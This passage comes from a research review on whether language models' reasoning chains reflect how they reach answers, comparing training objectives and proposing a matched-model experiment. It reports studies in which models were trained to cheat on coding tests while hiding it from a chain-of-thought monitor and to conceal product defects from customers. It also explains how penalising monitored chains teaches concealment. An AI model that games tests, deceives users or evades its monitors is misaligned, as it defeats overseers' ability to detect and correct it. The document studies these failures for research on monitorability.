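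The training improved the simulator's score by 35 points on planted hints. The score combines how often the simulator spots a hint's influence with how often it correctly finds none. The improvement was only 2 points on more general changes, such as asking for the least instead of the most, and the gains didn't extend to hints that argue against an answer. The models may therefore have learned mainly to admit that a hint persuaded them, rather than to report whatever influenced them.

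This is evidence about disclosure. Hase and Potts state that a trained model may still defer to professors as much as before, and they didn't reward it for using its arithmetic. They also found that larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before the training but gained more from it. Size and objective can evidently interact, and a study that varied only one of them would miss this.

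### Rewarding chains that make a difference to the output

The objective closest to rewarding reliance is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the chain tells us about the output beyond what the question already does. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, sample *n* chains $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and outputs $o_1, \dots, o_n$ for the same question, and reward each pair by

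$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, c_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, c_k)\right)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. The first term is the log probability of the output after its own chain. The second is the log of its average probability after all *n* chains. Suppose there are four chains and a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain but 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability is 0.9 after every chain, the reward is zero, because it doesn't matter which chain the model wrote.

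Swapping one chain for another is similar to the edits in earlier tests, so a high reward means that the output depends on the chain. It doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning is good, because a model could in principle get a higher reward by reaching different answers from different chains, whether or not those answers were correct.

Anwar and colleagues add a limit on how far the model's outputs after a given chain may drift from the original model's. This discourages the model from developing a private code that a monitor can't read. They also apply the mutual-information reward only to the tokens of the chain. The training is therefore meant to make the model write chains that already affect its output, rather than change how it uses a given chain.

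They first damaged three models' chains and then tried to repair them:

- They rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for short chains, which lowered a judge model's rating of how complete and readable its chains were from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on science questions. The new training recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On competition maths, it recovered 24%.
- They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to cheat on coding tests while hiding this from a monitor. Repair raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, with few extra false alarms. Cheating itself fell from 86% to 27% of solutions.
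- They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents until it concealed product defects from customers. Repair cut outright denials from 56% to 25% of the relevant cases, and the monitor caught 93% of the remaining ones, up from 40%.

Training can evidently make a chain much more informative without labels or feedback from a monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by the same group, shows that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, since a monitor may fail to extract the information. The coding result is harder to interpret because cheating also fell. Anwar and colleagues tested this by combining chains from one version of the model with answers from the other. The improvement came mainly from writing different chains, which the damaged model would also have turned into correct code. The model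 had largely switched to honest solutions, though the remaining cheating was also easier for the monitor to detect.

Their test of reliance gave weaker results. They sampled answers from longer and longer openings of each chain and looked for passages that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The table gives the share of chains with at least one such passage, with 95% intervals in brackets.

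| Model and questions | Before | After | Sentences per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, ethical judgements | 15% (8–22) | 18% (11–26) | 33 → 61 |
| The same, with a hint | 24% (16–33) | 32% (23–41) | 35 → 78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, graduate-level science | 42% (35–49) | 45% (38–53) | 71 → 115 |
| The same, after training for short chains | 37% (31–44) | 42% (35–49) | 24 → 35 |

All four shares rose, but the intervals overlap heavily. The chains also got longer, so each had more chances to contain an influential passage. Such passages became more frequent relative to length only in the model previously trained for short chains. Training probably increased reliance in that model, but its effect on the others is uncertain, even though the reward is close to a definition of reliance.

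### Rewarding individual steps

Other methods score each step separately. Gui and colleagues call a step faithful if the documents needed to answer the question support it. Their training method gives full credit to supported steps in a correct attempt and reduced credit to unsupported ones. In a wrong attempt, it applies the full penalty to the unsupported steps.

The reward for the answer also depends on how good the model was at the start. A model that was initially right 60% of the time and made up answers 30% of the time would earn 0.3 for a correct answer, lose 0.6 for a made-up one, and get nothing for wrongly declining to answer.

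The share of supported steps rose by 31.1% on the kinds of question used in training and by 6.5% on others. Compared with earlier outcome-RL methods, made-up answers fell by 4.7 percentage points and correct answers rose by 1.6. These gains are useful, but they don't show that the model used its steps to reach the answer, because it could cite the right document at every step and still answer from memory.

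*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* makes the most direct attempt to reward a model for relying on its written steps. Citing the fall in *RFEval* scores after RL, Basu and Chakraborty propose deleting a random step during training and rewarding the model if its answer changes. This rewards exactly what their necessity score measures, so it has the same problems. For example, it would penalise a model for checking its result by a second method. A model could also earn the reward by becoming fragile, so that any gap in the text changes its answer.

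Basu and Chakraborty tried the method on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 GSM8K problems. The average reward was −0.14, or −0.13 with an added stability constraint, compared with −0.34 for plain GRPO. These averages are not on the same scale, because GRPO's reward counts correct answers and the new method's reward counts changed answers. The comparison therefore doesn't support their claim of a large improvement. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure SLRC after training, so they can't say whether reliance rose.

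The one quantity they did track suggests the opposite. Their constraint uses a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's distribution of answers changes when a step is missing. It stayed at 0.0000035 during training, which suggests that deleting a step made almost no difference, since zero would mean no change. They interpret this value as the model remaining safely above a floor of −0.05, but a KL divergence can't be negative, so no model could fall below that floor.

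### Penalising what the chain reveals

An objective can also make a chain misleading, as it did in the Qwen model that cheated on coding tests. Anwar and colleagues trained that model to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its chain. The model cheated in most of its solutions, and the monitor caught almost none of this.

Penalizing chains of thought that mention a shortcut makes them less likely. If the shortcut still earns reward, an attempt that uses it without mentioning it scores better than one that mentions it. Training can therefore reinforce the attempts that leave it out, even if the model doesn't plan to conceal anything.

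To keep chains useful for monitoring, Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors or using the monitors' outputs as a training signal. It describes this policy in its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which thezvi quotes at length in *Gemini 4 Argon*. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat a monitor of its chain when it has a reason to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. The necessity argument would predict this, and it also matches the reward calculation, because hiding useful steps reduces the reward more where *q* − *p* is large.

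### From what training can do to what it has done

It is now fairly clear that a training objective can change disclosure. Hase and Potts increased disclosure by rewarding it, and Anwar and colleagues reduced it by training a model to evade a monitor. Yu and colleagues showed on their eight tasks that reliance can change too, but the objectives aimed at reliance have so far had effects that were either small or not measured.

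Training could produce gaps of the size seen among existing models. A gain of 35 points is large compared with the 50 points between the best and worst models in Young's survey, although the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But objectives may not explain the existing gaps. Nobody has shown that the models at the top of the survey were rewarded for disclosure, and Google's policy suggests that at least one large developer avoids some of the most obvious ways to reward it.

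Labels such as "RL-trained" and "trained by imitation" are also too coarse. GPT-OSS-120B would count as "RL-trained" both before and after Anwar and colleagues rewarded it for short chains, yet its chains became less complete. The transformers trained on corrupted data would all count as trained by imitation, but their reliance on the written step ranged from full to none. Two models with the same label can differ in length penalties, data filtering, and whether a reward for the output also altered the chain.

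Outsiders can rarely check these training details. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how such practices might shape models' reasoning, is limited to what developers of open models release. A gap between two finished models may well come from some difference in their training other than imitation versus RL.

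## How to test the claim with matched models

*RFEval*, the benchmark that plants flawed arguments in a model's reasoning, includes some pairs of models that differ mainly in size and others that differ mainly in training. Han and colleagues' scores for these pairs are the closest published comparison of the two factors:

| Change | Models | Score before and after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
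| Larger size | Qwen3, 8 to 32 billion parameters | 42.0% → 73.3% | +31.3 |
| Larger size | R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 to 32 billion | 61.4% → 64.2% | +2.9 |
| Larger size | R1-Distill-Llama, 8 to 70 billion | 58.5% → 56.5% | −2.0 |
| Larger size | gpt-oss, 20 to 120 billion | 32.1% → 27.5% | −4.6 |
| RL after SFT | MiMo-7B | 60.1% → 46.3% | −13.7 |
| RL after SFT | Olmo-3-7B | 61.4% → 50.9% | −10.5 |

Both training steps lowered the score by more than 10 points, while three of the four size steps changed it by less than 5. Han and colleagues conclude that failures are associated more with training than with scale. But the largest change in the table is a size step, so their conclusion depends heavily on whether the Qwen3 figure is reliable.

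### Qwen3-8B's empty chains

Qwen3-8B often wrote no reasoning when deciding whether to accept a research paper. A response without reasoning can hardly pass a test of whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and the model scored 3% on the paper-review problems. Han and colleagues dropped these problems from their later analyses, but the overall score of 42% evidently still includes them. Weighting the published task scores by the number of scored problems gives 42% with paper review and 49% without it. Leaving paper review out for both models reduces the difference between the two model sizes from 31 points to about 23.

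Empty chains probably affected other tasks too. Qwen3-8B's entire output averaged 98 tokens on logic problems and 139 on tables, compared with 1,608 and 955 for Qwen3-32B. Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's failures came from incoherence in its first run, before anyone had planted a flawed argument, while for Qwen3-32B the share was 3%. Counting only problems with a coherent first run, and still leaving out paper review, the scores would be roughly 64% and 72%. That makes the step about 8 points. (This assumes that the published breakdown of failures also leaves out paper review.)

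Even those 8 points aren't purely an effect of size, because Alibaba trained the smaller model mainly by distillation and used its full course of RL only on larger ones.

Each training comparison uses only single runs, and the Olmo comparison probably includes preference training. Changes in size and changes in training also have no common unit. Quadrupling a model's size and adding a particular amount of RL are both arbitrary choices, and a longer RL run or a bigger jump in size could change which has the larger effect. The claim that training matters more than size only makes sense for a stated range of each.

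### A different measure on the same Olmo models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested Olmo 3 at both 7 and 32 billion parameters and at several stages of training. Like Hase and Potts, they had a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question, such as a medical case with a different patient age. The second model made one prediction without the first model's explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

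$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised the accuracy of predictions from 71.2% to 81.4%, an NSG of about 36%.

In Olmo 3, NSG rose through post-training at both sizes. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model reached its highest value, 34.3%, after the longest RL training. *RFEval* scores for the 7-billion-parameter model fell after RL, so whether the same developer's training appears to help depends on the measure. NSG is closer to a measure of disclosure than of reliance, because an explanation can help someone predict a model's behaviour even if the model never used that explanation.

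Model size had a mixed effect on NSG. In Qwen3, NSG rose with each increase in size, from 11% at 0.6 billion parameters to 36% at 32 billion, but it peaked at 4 billion in Gemma 3 and showed no clear trend among proprietary models.

### A grid of 45 models

A better experiment would use one pretraining recipe at three sizes, say 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and give each size the same five treatments:

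| Treatment | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Base | None |
| SFT on chains | Imitate correct chains and answers |
| SFT on answers only | Imitate the same answers with the chains removed |
| Outcome RL | Write a chain and an answer, with a reward for a correct answer |
| Outcome RL plus reliance reward | The same, with a further reward when the answer depends on the chain |

Researchers would pretrain three base models at each of the three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They would then apply each of the four kinds of further training to a separate copy of each base model, for a total of 45 models including the nine base models. Any quirk of a base model would carry over to the models trained from it, so comparing models that share a base would largely cancel it out.

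The chains for SFT should come from the outcome-RL model of the same size, so that a stronger teacher model's reasoning patterns can't affect the comparison. Both groups then train on similar chains, but one learns by imitating them and the other by trial and error.

Yu and colleagues have tried a version of the last treatment. They added rewards for the chain's influence on the answer and for whether another model could reach the same answer from the chain. Both properties improved without a loss of accuracy. The grid should measure reliance with a test the reward didn't use, since a model can learn to do well on one particular test.

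No model in the grid goes through SFT on chains and then RL, yet the fall in *RFEval* scores appeared only with that order. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) instead reports that SFT on chains before RL made reasoning more faithful. A sixth treatment with both stages would add nine models and is probably the most valuable extension.

Pretraining would be the main expense. The *Olmo 3* report puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, with pretraining taking about 47 of the 56 days, so three pretraining runs at that size would cost more than $6 million. It would be cheaper to pretrain once per size and repeat only the later training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives some support for this, since the final losses of five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of only 0.008. But models with the same loss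 may still use their reasoning chains differently, so at least the 1-billion-parameter pretraining run would be worth repeating.

### What the treatments must share

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) lists ways earlier comparisons of SFT and RL were uneven. Some trained models without long reasoning chains or for only a short time, some used data of varying quality, and many started from chat models that already had other training.

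All four kinds of further training should use the same questions. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) did this for SFT and outcome RL, and also used the same base model and output format for both. RL gave better accuracy than SFT on every held-out task for Qwen3-4B, so matching the data doesn't make the two methods equivalent.

Prompts matter most for the base models, which haven't learned a chat format. Dhoot's problems with Olmo 3's base model arose even with three worked examples in the prompt. Every model in the grid should get the same worked examples, and researchers should report unreadable answers separately instead of counting them as changed or unchanged.

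Equal compute is harder to define. In RL the model generates many attempts for every update, so the same number of updates takes far more computation than in SFT. The simplest solution is to give each treatment the same total computation and save checkpoints during training, which also allows comparisons after equal numbers of updates.

RL should use the same chain-length limit for every model, with no penalty for shorter chains. If the RL models generate the chains used for SFT, the SFT and RL models should then produce chains of similar length. Researchers shouldn't correct any remaining gap by comparing only chains of equal length, because training affects length and the selected questions would differ between models.

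The grid of matched models should exclude preference training. When Fu and colleagues tested versions of Mistral-7B, both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO) weakened the link between the model's reasoning chain and its answer. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which studies models that depart from their assigned task without saying so, found that DPO contributed more to this problem than any other single training stage, while outcome RL had mixed and modest effects. The paper leaves it to future work to separate the effect of the training method from that of the training signal, which would require applying several methods to identical data.

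### Matching tasks on no-chain accuracy

If models of different sizes get the same questions, a difference in how much they rely on their step-by-step reasoning might come from size itself or from how easy the questions are for each model. The experiment should compare sizes twice, once on identical questions and once on questions that are equally hard for each model.

Matching models requires tasks with adjustable difficulty. For example, researchers could change how many numbers a model has to add until each base model gets about 20%, 50% or 80% of the sums right without a chain of thought. Xin's box-swapping task would need finer steps of difficulty, because accuracy without a chain of thought was already at chance with four swaps.

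Harder versions of a task also have longer chains, so researchers can't perfectly match both difficulty and length. They can at least make each edit with the same number of steps left.

Researchers should measure accuracy without a reasoning chain before post-training, because selecting questions afterwards can make a model's reliance on its chain appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose a test has 50 long problems and 50 short ones. A base model can't solve any of them without a chain, and it relies on its chain for 90% of the long problems and 50% of the short ones, or 70% overall. RL then teaches it to solve the short problems without a chain, but doesn't change how often it relies on its chain for either kind. If the researchers keep only the problems that each model fails without a chain, all 100 count before RL but only the 50 long ones count afterwards, so reliance appears to rise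 from 70% to 90%.

Adjusting for accuracy after training can hide a real effect. Suppose a model relies on its chain of thought for 90% of the problems it can't solve without it and 50% of those it can. If RL raises the model's no-chain accuracy from 30% to 60%, reliance falls from 78% to 66%. Someone who compared reliance separately for the problems each model can and can't solve without the chain would find no effect of RL, even though RL caused the whole 12-point drop. That comparison helps explain how RL changes reliance, but it doesn't measure RL's overall effect.

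### A regression for the results

Let *Y* be 1 if model *m* follows an edit to its chain on question *q*, and 0 if it doesn't. A suitable regression is

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{mq}=1)}{P(Y_{mq}=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_m + \sum_{k=1}^{4}(\tau_k + \gamma_k S_m)\,T_{km} + \delta A_{mq} + b_m + r_m + v_q.$$

The left side is the log odds of following the edit, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. The terms on the right are:

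- $S_m$ is size, measured as the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters divided by 7 billion. It is 0 for the middle size, and $\beta_1$ gives the effect of a tenfold increase for base models.
- $T_{km}$ is 1 if model *m* had treatment *k* and 0 otherwise. The base model is the point of comparison, so $\tau_k$ is the effect of treatment *k* at 7 billion parameters.
- $\gamma_k$ is the interaction. It shows how much the effect of treatment *k* changes when size grows tenfold.
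- $A_{mq}$ is the no-chain accuracy that model *m*'s own base model had on questions of this type. The difficulty view predicts that δ is clearly negative.
- $b_m$, $r_m$ and $v_q$ allow for chance differences between base models, between later training runs and between questions.

A fall from 50% to 40% corresponds to a τ of about −0.41. The estimated effect of size is the total effect on identical questions unless *A* is included, in which case it is whatever effect remains at equal difficulty. Including *A* doesn't hide any effect of the treatments, because researchers measured *A* before the treatments began.

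A straight line in *S* can't fit a hump like the one Lanham and colleagues found, so the analysis should also treat the three sizes as separate categories.

### What each view predicts

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty argue that if RL determines faithfulness, scale should not. But if RL is only one influence on faithfulness, scale could also have an effect, and RL might work better in larger models. Researchers can use the grid to distinguish these possibilities if they decide in advance which results would count against each view. The 10-point margin below is a judgement about what would matter in practice.

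| View | Predicted result | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Size decides | On identical questions, reliance falls with size once models can use a chain; treatments at one size differ little | Reliance doesn't fall even where larger models need the chain less, or treatments at one size differ by more than the three sizes do |
| Outcome RL makes reasoning genuine | RL models rely on their chains more than SFT models at every size | The average advantage of RL over SFT on chains is reliably below 10 points |
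| Outcome RL weakens reasoning | RL models rely on their own steps less than SFT models, even on problems they can't do without a chain | Reliance is equal or higher after RL, or falls only when the planted reasoning came from another model |
| Difficulty relative to ability decides | Reliance tracks no-chain accuracy; size adds little at equal difficulty | At equal no-chain accuracy, models still differ by more than 10 points by size or treatment |

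A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't by itself refute a view that predicts one. Rejecting a view that predicts a large effect requires a confidence interval that excludes effects of 10 points or more.

SFT on answers only is the sharpest test of the difficulty view because it can raise a model's no-chain accuracy without rewarding or penalising written steps. Researchers could randomly choose which tasks each model is trained on this way. If the difficulty view is right, reliance on the chain should fall most on the tasks where no-chain accuracy rose most. For the other treatments, comparisons at equal no-chain accuracy after training are weaker evidence because they have the selection problems described above.

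### Measuring the three properties

The main test of reliance should follow Xin's design, with separate figures for how often a model follows the edit, returns to the correct path, or makes an unrelated mistake.

Three extra versions of the test would help researchers allow for recomputation and other side effects of editing:

| Version | In the pens problem | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless edit | Reword "3 × 12 = 36" but keep the 36 | How often any interruption changes the answer |
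| Hidden question | Replace the step with "46 pens in all" and remove the question | Whether the model was recomputing from the question |
| The model's own error | Use a wrong step from one of its failed attempts | Whether it reacts to errors it wouldn't normally write |

If a model follows the edit only when the question is hidden, it can use the written number but normally gets the answer another way. In all of these versions, the model could still silently recompute from earlier steps, so researchers should run the regression both with and without the cases where the model returned to the correct path.

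Hint tests can measure how often a model discloses the hints it follows, but training also changes how often it follows them, and therefore which questions count. Suppose one model follows hints on 50% of questions and conceals this in 40% of those cases, while another follows them on 10% and conceals this in 80%. The second model has the worse disclosure rate, yet it hides a hint's influence on 8% of all questions, compared with 20% for the first. Researchers should report both the disclosure rate and the share of all questions on which the model hides a hint's influence. NSG would be a useful addition because it doesn't require the model to be misled. Mayne and colleagues argue that tests that rely on misleading the model become less informative as models improve.

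Coherence can be measured from unedited outputs, but the judge has to use the same unit for every model, either individual steps or the whole chain. When Han and colleagues checked agreement between individual steps instead of treating the chain as one block, Qwen3-32B's *RFEval* score fell from 73% to 47%. The judge shouldn't know which treatment a model had, and people should label a sample of outputs from every treatment.

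### How many questions and training runs

Suppose one model follows 50% of edits and another follows 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.5(1-0.5)+0.4(1-0.4)]}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 385$$

questions. Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Giving both models the same questions can reduce the number. If 20% of questions change from followed to not followed and 10% change the other way, about 230 are enough.

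These questions can show that two finished models differ, but not that the training objective caused the difference. Another run with the same objective and a different seed might have given a different result. The sample size for a claim about objectives is therefore the number of training runs, however many questions each model answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, accepts a single run for some measurements whose variation is known and small, but not for a 2-point gain from RL.

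Results can vary widely between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 4.4 points in average accuracy across three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seeds. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents trained Qwen3-4B-Base, most standard deviations across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one was 6.9.

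If the standard deviation of reliance between runs is σ, and each treatment has *m* runs with *n* questions each, the standard error of the difference between two treatments is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)},$$

where *p* is the share of edits that the models follow. With σ at 4.4 points, three runs and 385 questions, the standard error is about 4.1 points. Comparing three runs with three others would then detect a true difference of 10 points only about 45% of the time. Even unlimited questions would raise this to only about 56%.

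The full grid does better because it has nine runs of each treatment. If the effect is similar at all three sizes, the grid has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. It is much worse at detecting interactions, since the effect of RL would have to differ by about 17 points between the smallest and largest models to give the same chance of detection.

With the same σ, two unrelated runs of one recipe would differ by up to about 12 points 95% of the time. Of the drops across training steps in *RFEval*, MiMo's 13.7 points is just outside that range and Olmo's 10.5 is inside it. The comparison is rough because σ comes from accuracy in a different model, and an RL run that starts from the same SFT model should vary less. Three runs also give a very poor estimate of σ, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Before running the whole grid, researchers should repeat one treatment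 that needs little compute perhaps ten times at the smallest size to find out how much reliance varies.

### What open models already supply

Several developers have released models that fill part of the grid:

| Family | Usable models | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Base, SFT, DPO and RL versions at 7 and 32 billion parameters; RL directly from the base model at 7 billion | No third size, no clean SFT on answers only, no direct RL at 32 billion |
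| MiMo | Base, SFT only, RL only, and SFT then RL at 7 billion | One size |
| Qwen3 | Base and post-trained pairs from 0.6 to 14 billion; post-trained only at 32 billion | No separate SFT and RL versions of each model |
| OLMo 2 | Base, SFT, DPO and RL versions at 7, 13 and 32 billion | Different tuning and RL method at 32 billion |

Qwen3 is the most useful family for testing the effect of size, because Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens to train each size that Xin tested. The larger Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models were trained on more tokens than the smaller ones, so comparing sizes in those families also means comparing different amounts of data. The three OLMo 2 sizes did not all get the same post-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers chose the 32-billion-parameter model's post-training settings separately and switched its RL to GRPO.

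Olmo 3 comes closest to the whole design. It fills five of the fifteen combinations of size and treatment, with one run in each: base and SFT on chains at both sizes, and direct outcome RL at 7 billion parameters. Its Instruct models don't supply the treatment of SFT on answers only. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* explains that their SFT starts from a model already trained on about 2.3 million chains. The base models have also had some training on reasoning chains, which the institute deliberately included in the last part of pretraining.

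The institute also released many intermediate versions from some of the direct RL runs. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used one series trained on code and found that the model's recall of facts from its prompt fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. A test that tried to read the same facts from its activations showed no clear trend. Researchers could run a reliance test on the same series to see when any change begins, though the paper warns that comparisons between public training stages don't isolate an objective.

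No newer Olmo language family appears in the August to November 2026 news items from Ai2 (the Allen Institute). For now, the easiest useful step is to run the same reliance tests on the base, SFT, DPO and RL versions of Olmo 3 at both sizes. All eight models already exist, so this requires no training, and it would show whether the drop in *RFEval* comes with preference training or with RL. The SFT data is public, so the next step could be to remove its reasoning chains and train the 7-billion-parameter base model on the answers alone.
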